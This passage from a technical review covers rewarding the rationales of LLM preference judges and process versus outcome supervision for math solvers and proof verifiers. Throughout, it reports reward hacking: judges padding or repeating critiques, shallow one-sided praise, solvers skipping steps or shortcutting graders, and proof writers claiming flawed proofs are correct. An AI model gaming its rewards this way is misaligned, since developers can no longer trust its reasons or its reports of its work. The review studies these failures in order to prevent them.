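If its third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. Rationale consistency is 0.75 in both cases, so this reward gives the judge an extra incentive to put the main reasons first.

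Lai and colleagues' method, R-Align, uses a stricter reward. A judgment earns 1 only if its verdict is right and a meta-judge accepts its rationale; otherwise it earns 0. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, as it had for the test sets. Using Gemini as the meta-judge throughout training would have cost too much, so they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model whose decisions agreed fairly well with Gemini's (F1 of 84% on HelpSteer3 and 91% on RewardBench 2).

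The third design, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one. It adds a bonus of λ, which is at most 1, if the verdict is right and its critique is similar enough to the raters'. GPT-5-mini, which measures the similarity, agreed with people on 42 of the 49 critiques used to test graders.

Suppose the raters' only reason in the Everest example is that "100 °C" is wrong, and the meta-judge accepts any rationale that includes this error. Four possible judgments would earn these rewards:

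| Judgment | Verdict only | Multiplied | R-Align | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A because "100 °C" is wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Picks A for its structure, then notes that "100 °C" is wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Picks A for its structure alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a judge writes all four judgments, the average verdict-only reward is 0.75, so GRPO makes all three that pick A more likely, including the one based on structure alone. With a bonus of λ = 0.5, the average is 1, which equals the reward for the structure-only judgment, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. With the multiplied reward, training discourages that judgment as much as it discourages picking B.

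The multiplied reward and R-Align therefore give no credit for lucky guesses, but grading errors do more harm under them. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a valid reason missing from the reference gets no reward from either, while the bonus scheme still gives it 1 for the verdict.

### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

Most preference datasets have no human critiques. The training data for the bonus scheme contained about 36,000 pairs with critiques, all from HelpSteer3, and about 128,000 pairs with only a preference label. Wang and colleagues trained a meta-judge called MetaRM to cover the pairs without critiques.

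Like a scalar reward model, MetaRM outputs a single number. It reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, then predicts the reward that the critique would earn under the bonus scheme. It learns this from the pairs that have human critiques. On the other pairs, a right verdict earns:

1 + max(0, prediction − 1)

A prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives 1. A wrong verdict still earns 0.

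The judge's critiques change as it trains, so a fixed MetaRM gradually becomes less accurate. The team therefore updated the MetaRM at every step, using the judge's latest critiques of the pairs that had human critiques. In a test where half of the pairs had human critiques, one judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 55.5% with the updated MetaRM, 54.9% with a fixed one and 53.5% with none. A second judge averaged 63.6%, 62.7% and 61.7%, respectively.

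Without MetaRM, offering the bonus only on pairs with human critiques did worse than offering no bonus. The team attributes this to inconsistent rewards, since a good critique could receive a bonus on one pair and none on the next.

The benefit on the full training set was modest. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% for its 7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained without the bonus. But the seven scores used for the 64.8% figure average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2. Each training step took 26% longer with the bonus.

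### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

In the experiments with the multiplied reward, both kinds of training improved the judge's verdicts at almost the same rate, but they had opposite effects on its rationale consistency. Verdict-only training lowered consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the multiplied reward raised it to 0.37. On the creative-writing pairs, verdict-only training lowered it from 0.24 to 0.17, and the multiplied reward raised it only to 0.25.

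Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the reasons by type of flaw. One-sided praise, where a reason praises one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% of reasons to 62% under verdict-only training. With the multiplied reward, it fell to 0.05%. Verdict-only training also made two other flaws more common: reasons that mentioned only style, and claims too vague to check.

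The team argues that the judge stops looking for evidence because finding it takes work and barely changes the reward. They also suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The text of a rationale can't confirm this, but a judge that did this would probably praise only one response.

Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one judge but not consistently in another. They trained judges with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, using either the verdict-only reward or R-Align. Spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose rationale fails the check, changed as follows:

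| Judge and test set | Before training | Verdict only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |

On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised the 14B judge's label accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge got 14 more verdicts right, but the number of correct verdicts with an acceptable rationale fell by 44, a drop that an ordinary accuracy test would not show.

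After verdict-only training, the 8B judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 stayed at 72.9%. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on that test set and rose by about one or two points on the other two. Verdict-only training therefore does not always make reasons much worse, but it did not make them much better either. R-Align lowered spurious correctness for both judges on every test set.

### Effects on policies

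All three teams also used their judges to train policies. With the multiplied reward, the policy scored 69.1% on the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard v2, a test in which a language model compares answers, while a policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On the test's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

A policy trained with the bonus-scheme judge also did better than one trained with a verdict-only judge. When four language models compared the two policies' answers, the bonus-scheme policy won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%, with the rest ties. Its lead was 23 percentage points when Gemini 3 Pro compared the answers but 6 when Kimi K2.5 did. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain its lead.

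Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of their judges. It scored as follows on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting policy | 8B judge, verdict only | 8B judge, R-Align | 14B judge, verdict only | 14B judge, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
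| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (open-ended requests) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
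| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

R-Align raised the average score by about two points over verdict-only training for both judges. It did worse than verdict-only training on IFBench and MultiChallenge with the 8B judge, and slightly worse on LiveCodeBench with the 14B judge. With either method of training the judge, most mathematics, science and programming scores fell below those of the starting policy, and R-Align mainly reduced these losses.

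Training the judge on verdicts alone made little difference to the policy's average score. Policies trained with these judges averaged 57.6 (8B) and 59.4 (14B), compared with 58.1 and 59.1 for policies whose judges had no extra training.

### A correlation from seven reward models

Lai and colleagues also tested whether a judge's benchmark scores predict the quality of the policy it is used to train. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs for which the judge got both the verdict and the rationale right had a correlation of 0.95 with average policy performance, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy alone.

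These figures come from only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large influence on the result. It had about the same label accuracy as the untrained 14B judge but far more spurious correctness. The policy trained with RRM-32B earned more and more reward while its benchmark scores fell, whereas the policy trained with the 14B judge kept improving. That contrast is good evidence that label accuracy can miss important differences between reward models.

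Without RRM-32B, the published averages for the other six judges give correlations of 0.90 for verdict plus rationale and 0.81 for label accuracy. The gap also narrows on the other two test sets, to 0.81 against 0.66 and 0.93 against 0.65. Checking the rationale still predicts policy quality better on all three test sets, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between 0.95 and 0.37. The six judges also come from only two starting models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of reward model.

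### How rationale rewards fail

Rewarding the rationale alone does not work. In the work that introduced the multiplied reward, a judge trained this way gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict.

Rewarding only the verdict doesn't penalize a model for a rationale that contradicts it, as long as the verdict is right. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested models that judge whether images are persuasive. Models trained on rationales written to fit the correct verdict scored about 7 points higher on agreement between rationale and verdict than models rewarded only for their verdicts.

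In the bonus scheme, using MetaRM's prediction as the whole reward gave unpredictable results. One judge's average accuracy was slightly higher than with the combined reward (55.8% against 55.5%), but the other's was lower (61.4% against 63.6%), and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. MetaRM had learned to predict a reward that included the verdict, so even a meta-judge that takes the verdict into account may not be a safe substitute for checking the verdict against the label.

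Judges also learned to exploit how graders measured similarity. When the team rewarded recall, the judge wrote far too many criticisms, because an extra one never lowers recall. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

Switching to the F1 score should have fixed this, but late in long training runs the judge began repeating the same critique, and its rationale reward rose while its verdicts got worse. The team then instructed the grader to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

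The score in the multiplied reward has a similar weakness. A reason that matches nothing lowers the score only if a matching reason comes after it, so adding reasons to the end of the list can't lower the score. With four human reasons and three already matched, a fourth match in twentieth place would still add (4/20)/4 = 0.05. Wang and colleagues do not report judges exploiting this, but they could plausibly do so in a longer training run.

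Better critiques might not lead to better policies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Writing it after the verdict gave the best average policy performance in 12 of 16 settings. The paper suggests that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weaker judge if the judge writes it before the verdict. All three rewards in this section have the judge give its reasons first, so they may suit stronger judges better.

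### Tests by other teams

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to an independent replication. It retrained judges with the multiplied reward and the bonus scheme, plus a verdict-only version for comparison, using two starting models and 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The Gemma judges were then used to train policies.

| Training reward | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B judge | Accuracy, Gemma 3 12B judge | Policy's creative writing score |
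|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% | 19.2 |
| Multiplied | 65.9% | 66.6% | 18.9 |
| Bonus scheme | 66.3% | 67.2% | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% | 21.4 |

Neither earlier reward was clearly better than verdict-only training, for judges or for policies. The multiplied reward needs human reasons, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. Matching verdict-only accuracy with a fifth of the data could even count in its favour. The bonus scheme did not have this limit, since MetaRM let it use all the pairs. Li and colleagues were also promoting their own method and may have tuned the others less carefully.

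Their method keeps the bonus but changes how it grades a critique. One model lists the key points that a sound critique of the pair should cover, and another marks each as correctly covered (m), missing (u) or misstated (e). The score is:

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three of four points and omits the last scores 6/7 = 0.86. If it misstates the last point instead, it scores 6/8 = 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. When every judgment of a pair is wrong, the judge also gets one chance to revise. It sees the list of points and marks, but not which response won.

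Removing the bonus from this method raised the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8% and lowered the Gemma judge's average accuracy by about two points. This supports the idea of rewarding reasons. But when the team stopped updating the model that lists the key points, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below that of the verdict-only judge. The quality of the reference seems to matter at least as much as having one.

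Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) at Netflix got mixed results from a related approach, described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. They used language models to judge short messages that tell viewers why Netflix recommended a title. Instead of retraining the judge, they had a language model revise its written instructions. In one version, the revising model saw only the judge's wrong verdicts. In the other, it also saw cases where the judge had correctly rejected a message but for a different reason from the human rater's. A meta-judge found these cases, and people agreed with its decisions on 98.6% of 300 examples.

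The team compared the versions on three criteria. On one, revisions based on verdicts alone always made the judge much worse at catching bad messages, while including reasons made it better. On another, including reasons caught more bad messages but rejected more good ones. On the third, the original instructions already worked well and the two versions were indistinguishable. Wrong reasons matter in this system because a second model uses them to rewrite rejected messages.

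### Better judgment or closer imitation

All three original rewards measure how well a rationale matches a reference, so a higher match after training is not surprising. A judge could learn which complaints HelpSteer3 raters tend to make without getting better at finding faults. The results on creative writing suggest that some of this happened. The multiplied reward raised rationale consistency by 0.12 on the kind of data used in training, but by only 0.01 on creative writing. It did prevent the decline caused by verdict-only training.

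A judge trained with the bonus scheme used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a verdict-only judge. The bonus-trained judge used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Its more specific language could come from better judgment or from learning how the raters wrote.

Tests with objectively correct answers are harder to pass by imitation. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise correct answers to difficult questions, the multiplied reward raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for one judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for another. In a test of the bonus scheme, judges picked the best of eight computer programs. Their picks passed 86.0% of tasks. A verdict-only judge's picks passed 75.0%, slightly fewer than the 77.1% passed with no judge.

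The policies trained with R-Align offer similar evidence. Their only reward was +1 or −1, based on the judge's verdict, so more convincing rationales could have helped only if the verdicts also improved. In mathematics, science and programming, R-Align beat verdict-only training in seven of eight comparisons. The gains were larger on open-ended requests, but a language model graded those and may have shared some of Gemini 3 Pro's preferences.

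Judges could still reach better verdicts because the references include information that labels lack about which facts mattered, rather than because the judges' reasons are linked to their decisions. But copying human critiques does not seem to be enough. When Li and colleagues trained two judges only to reproduce them, average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for one and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for the other, and both were less accurate than the verdict-only judges.

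Sun and colleagues trained judges with DeCert, their method for scoring rationales without a reference. For each pair they collected eight judgments from two language models. If some verdicts were right and others wrong, they trained the judge to prefer the best judgment to the worst. If all eight were right, they compared the best and worst rationales, provided their scores differed by more than 0.25.

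These comparisons between right verdicts account for most of the judge's improvement on HelpSteer3-Atomic, since its score without them was 0.221 instead of 0.262. The training used no human reasons, which is good evidence that the improvement isn't pure imitation. The full method also did better than verdict-only training on the same source data. For the judge based on Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench. These JudgeBench figures are lower than those above partly because a judge had to give the right verdict with the responses shown in both orders.

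Sun and colleagues also tested the published R-Align 8B judge. It scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench, about the same as their verdict-only judge. The two judges learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of R-Align's reward, but it shows no sign of a large advantage in accuracy.

DeCert's clearest improvement came in the earlier test with edited responses. After training, the judge based on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment 88.9% of the time (up from 64.5%) and repeated an outdated claim 11.1% of the time (down from 34.0%). A judge that had only memorised typical complaints would be unlikely to improve this much. But the comparison was with the untrained judge, so some of the gain may have come from learning to give better verdicts.

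## Grading the steps of a solution or only its answer

Rewarding a judge's reasons is hard partly because people disagree about which reasons are good. This is easier in mathematics, where a grader can check each line of a solution, so researchers have used it to compare outcome supervision (grading only the final answer) with process supervision (grading the steps too).

### Similar answers, different steps

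Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples, generated its own solutions and trained on those with the right final answer, even if the steps were wrong.

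Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The team then chose one, either by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model. For each method, people looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
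| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced almost the same number of right answers, but training on answers alone led to many more wrong steps in the solutions that reached them. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and gave the right answer of 12.

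The exact rates depend on who checks the steps. Two people graded each solution, and the table shows averages. For the 19.8% figure, both graders found a wrong step in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

The reward model trained only on answers was a fairly good judge of steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

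This also made the reward model a better training signal than the answers themselves. When the team used it in place of the answer check during reinforcement learning, the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. A reward model that has learned what valid steps look like can give a low score to a solution that includes "2 days in a day" but ends in 12, which an answer check would accept.

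### Choosing solutions with step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues ran a larger comparison at OpenAI on MATH, a harder set of problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The team published the labels as the PRM800K dataset.

The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. Ten steps at 99% give a score of 0.90. If one of the ten is at 20%, the score drops to 0.18. When this model picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its picks had the right answer, which beat majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, against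 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that both kinds of supervision gave similar answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scale. Their experiments suggest that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that more process supervision does better. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

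There are two reasons to be careful with the OpenAI result. The team graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so a solution with the right answer but a wrong step counted as a success. They also mostly asked people to label solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model had rated highly. This found mistakes efficiently, but the dataset probably contains few right answers reached by wrong steps as a result.

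### Two ways to label a whole solution

The two large reward models learned from different solutions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of step labels. For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. They used their large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers.

One experiment compared step labels with two kinds of outcome supervision for training a small reward model. In the first, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. In the second, it counted as correct only if a large model accepted every step, but the small model still received one label for the whole solution.

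Take the problem of simplifying 16/64, which equals 1/4:

| Solution | Answer check | Large model's label for the whole solution | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16 to get 1/4 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Crosses out both sixes to get 1/4 | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Divides both numbers by 8 to get 2/8, then simplifies this to 1/8 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct, then incorrect |

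Crossing out the sixes is an invalid step that happens to give the right answer, and only the answer check rewards it. Step labels are more informative about the last solution because they show where the mistake is, not just that there is one.

Step labels produced the best reward models, followed by the large model's whole-solution labels and then answer checks. The gap between answer checks and whole-solution labels is therefore roughly the harm done by treating lucky solutions as correct. Step labels also show where the mistake is, and their lead over whole-solution labels is roughly the benefit of that information. Neither estimate is exact, since the large model sometimes mislabels steps. It rejected any step it rated more than 20% likely to be wrong, so it may also have rejected some good solutions.

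Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. That baseline suits a general comparison of the two kinds of supervision, but the difference between the two baselines is more useful for studying labels that are right for the wrong reasons.

### Flawed solutions during training

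Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, followed what happens to lucky solutions over a long run of reinforcement learning, which neither of those studies did. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, check three other models' solutions that had correct final answers. It found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of these solutions.

They then trained one model with rewards based only on its answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that had flawed steps stayed at around 30%. Correct answers with flawed steps therefore made up a growing share of all attempts. For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, that share rises from 6% to 18%.

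Ding and colleagues also tried treating flawed solutions as wrong. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up solving more problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The researchers conclude that flawed solutions are useful early in training, when the model can rarely produce a sound one, but harmful later, when rewarding them reinforces bad habits such as guessing.

Their method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a right answer with a flawed step and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the same reward of 0 can encourage or discourage a solution:

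- **Early in training.** Of eight attempts, one is sound, two are flawed and five are wrong. The average reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5. The flawed attempts are above average, so training makes them more likely.
- **Later in training.** Five attempts are sound, two are flawed and one is wrong. The average is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The flawed attempts are now below average, so training makes them less likely.

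The switch happens automatically when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. FAPO did better than ordinary training on two mathematics tests and one science test, produced a smaller share of flawed solutions, and added less than 20% to the training time.

FAPO needs a model that can find flawed steps quickly. Ding and colleagues trained a small one, but a detector too can be right for the wrong reasons, by guessing that a solution is flawed without finding the flaw. They therefore reduced its reward according to how far the step it picked was from the real mistake. If a ten-step solution went wrong at step 3 and the detector picked step 7, it lost 4/10 of a point.

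The team tried giving the solver a more detailed reward, based on the share of steps before the first mistake. The solver learned to write down only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, and its progress stalled.

### Errors a solver can learn to exploit

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect automatic graders. They point out that rewarding a flawed solution with the right answer is a false positive if developers want valid reasoning, but correct if they only want a right answer.

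Random grading errors mostly slow training down. In theory, they multiply the learning signal by:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Suppose that of 100 attempts, 42 are sound, 18 are flawed but have right answers, and 40 have wrong answers. An answer check wrongly rewards 18 of the 58 attempts (31%) that developers would want to reject. If the check never rejects a sound attempt, J is 0.69, and the model should still learn to favor sound attempts.

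However, flawed solutions differ from random errors because a model can learn to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi find that whether a model can learn to do this matters more than how common the errors are. In one experiment they describe, randomly reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a grader that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

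Guessing a mathematical answer earns rewards less reliably than that, since the guess has to be right. This may be why flawed solutions persisted in Ding and colleagues' training run without becoming dominant. The result can be worse when a shortcut reliably passes the grader. In a logic test where models had to find general rules, the grader checked only the models' classifications of the examples. Trained models learned to list the classifications without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

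A reward model that grades each step can still reward the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi describe a solver whose score on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% after it was trained to maximize reward from a step-grading model. In another case they describe, 43% of the reward a solver had gained disappeared when researchers rephrased its solutions, so much of the gain had come from wording. Gupta and Joshi also cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

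### A proof checker that could invent mistakes

A proof has no final answer to check, so a grader has to assess the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs, then used it to train another model to write them. The grader, which they call a verifier, lists any problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.

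To train the verifier, mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs of contest problems. The verifier's reward was:

1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|

This reward does not depend on the list of problems. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score gets full marks even if none of the problems it lists are real. The verifier also has only three scores to choose from, and always answering 0.5 would get at least half marks on every proof.

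Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, in which another model grades the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians first scored a set of analyses on whether the reported problems existed and justified the verifier's score. The team trained a meta-verifier on these judgments and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, which is also 0, 0.5 or 1.

Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because it leaves out a simple case:

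| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Reward for the score alone | Reward with meta-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an algebra mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the missing case but treats it as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | At most 0.5 |

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. A developer who looked only at score accuracy would have missed this change. But the same meta-verifier supplied the reward, so part of the increase may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

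This multiplied reward has the same form as one of the rewards for preference judges, but that reward depends on whether people mentioned the same point. The meta-verifier checks whether a reported problem is really there, so a verifier can earn credit for a real flaw that the mathematicians overlooked.

### Teaching the proof writer to admit mistakes

Shao and colleagues also wanted the proof writer to check its own work. Before they trained it to do so, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They had it write an assessment after each proof and set its reward to:

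0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment

The verifier provides the proof score, and the writer's own score earns more the closer it is to that. These are some possible results, assuming that honest assessments get full marks for quality:

- A perfect proof that the writer recognises as perfect earns 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.
- A perfect proof that the writer wrongly scores 0 earns 0.76.
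- A worthless proof that the writer admits is worthless earns 0.24.
- A worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns 0.

Honesty about a bad proof thus pays better than bluffing, but much less than fixing the proof.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The team had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used meta-verification to check the problems it reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

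Meta-verification works because confirming a reported mistake is easier than finding one. The whole system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grades. They show that the whole system can produce valid proofs, but not how much meta-verification contributed.

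### A mathematical case for outcome supervision

Step labels are expensive and may be unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total rewards need not take vastly more data than learning from step rewards.

In their setting, a solver takes H steps, each step has a true reward, and the developer sees only the total. The developer looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals in n recorded attempts. For any policy, the error in its estimated total reward is then at most proportional to:

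H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the developer considers, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the recorded attempts cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio, across every action in every situation, of how often the policy takes the action to how often the action appears in the records.

The main advance is that C measures how well the records cover individual steps. Earlier reasoning suggested that they had to cover whole attempts, which is much harder. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps. If the recorded attempts chose at random and the new policy always takes the first option, it takes that option twice as often as the records do at each step, so C is 2. But the new policy's complete sequence of choices is 2^10 = 1,024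 times as common as in the records.

That advantage can disappear for language models. If the situation at each step is all the text so far, as developers often assume, then the situation at the last step contains the whole attempt, and the two ratios are equal. The guarantee still holds, but it may require an impractical amount of data. It also assumes that the true reward function is among those the developer considers.

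For solutions with lucky answers, a more important assumption is that the total is the sum of the true rewards of all the steps. This holds for an exam in which a teacher marks every line but tells the student only the total. With enough exams, the student could work out which kinds of step lose marks. The assumption fails if the teacher looks only at the last line. That teacher would give full marks to a student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and no number of such marks would reveal the mistake. Jia and colleagues therefore show that outcome supervision can efficiently teach whatever the outcome measures, which may not include valid reasoning.

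The paper extends the result to preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The same limit applies, because these labels must depend on the total reward of the steps.

Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can build a valid step reward from outcomes by measuring how much each step raises or lowers the expected final reward. In practice, they can estimate this by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. This again measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is valid. Crossing out the sixes is an invalid step, but a solver that has taken it is certain to get the right answer.

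### Learning to check steps from answers

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) offer more practical evidence for outcome supervision. They trained models to grade solutions. The grader reasons in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. Only this last decision affects its reward, but the reward reinforces everything the grader wrote. Training should therefore encourage the grader to check steps carefully if doing so leads to better decisions.

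In mathematics, the test was to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. A grader with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human step labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, though it started from an older language model. Another grader improved by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving marks, while a version that gave marks without reasoning first improved by only 0.7 points.

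Fan and colleagues explain the transfer with a formula from information theory. The grader's reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are valid:

uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty from the grader's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the validity of every step is known

Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before the grader reasons about it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A grader that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of that uncertainty. If knowing which steps are valid would leave only 0.1 bits, the grader's reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about which steps are valid.

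If the steps resolve much less of the uncertainty, leaving 0.6 bits, the result is negative and the formula guarantees nothing. Even in the best case it guarantees only 1 bit, which could show only that there is a mistake somewhere. The test results are therefore much stronger evidence that these graders learned to locate mistakes than the formula is.

With this method, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect it learned to identify wrong solutions from signs other than the faulty step. A version of the same model with more training in step-by-step reasoning improved at both tasks.

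Gains were smaller for AI agents that search the web or use other tools. The 4-billion-parameter grader's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it never looked for some piece of evidence, so the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of any particular step.

In mathematics, finding a wrong step usually settles whether a solution is correct. A judge comparing two chatbot answers may find a flaw in one and still not know which is better, and may predict the label well enough from length or tone without finding any flaw. This difference helps explain why training on verdicts alone had different effects on preference judges, whose reasons sometimes got worse.

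### How many right answers hide a wrong step

Several researchers have observed that invalid reasoning rarely produces the right answer to a mathematics problem. Uesato and colleagues made this point, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found few such cases among 500 problems. Yet other studies report what look like very high rates:

| Study | Rate | Share of what | Who checked |
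|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 3.4–19.8% | Correct solutions to grade-school problems | People |
| Ding and colleagues | 20–40% | Correct solutions from three models | Qwen3-32B |
| *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) | 44.4% | Flagged steps in 90 correct solutions | The researchers |

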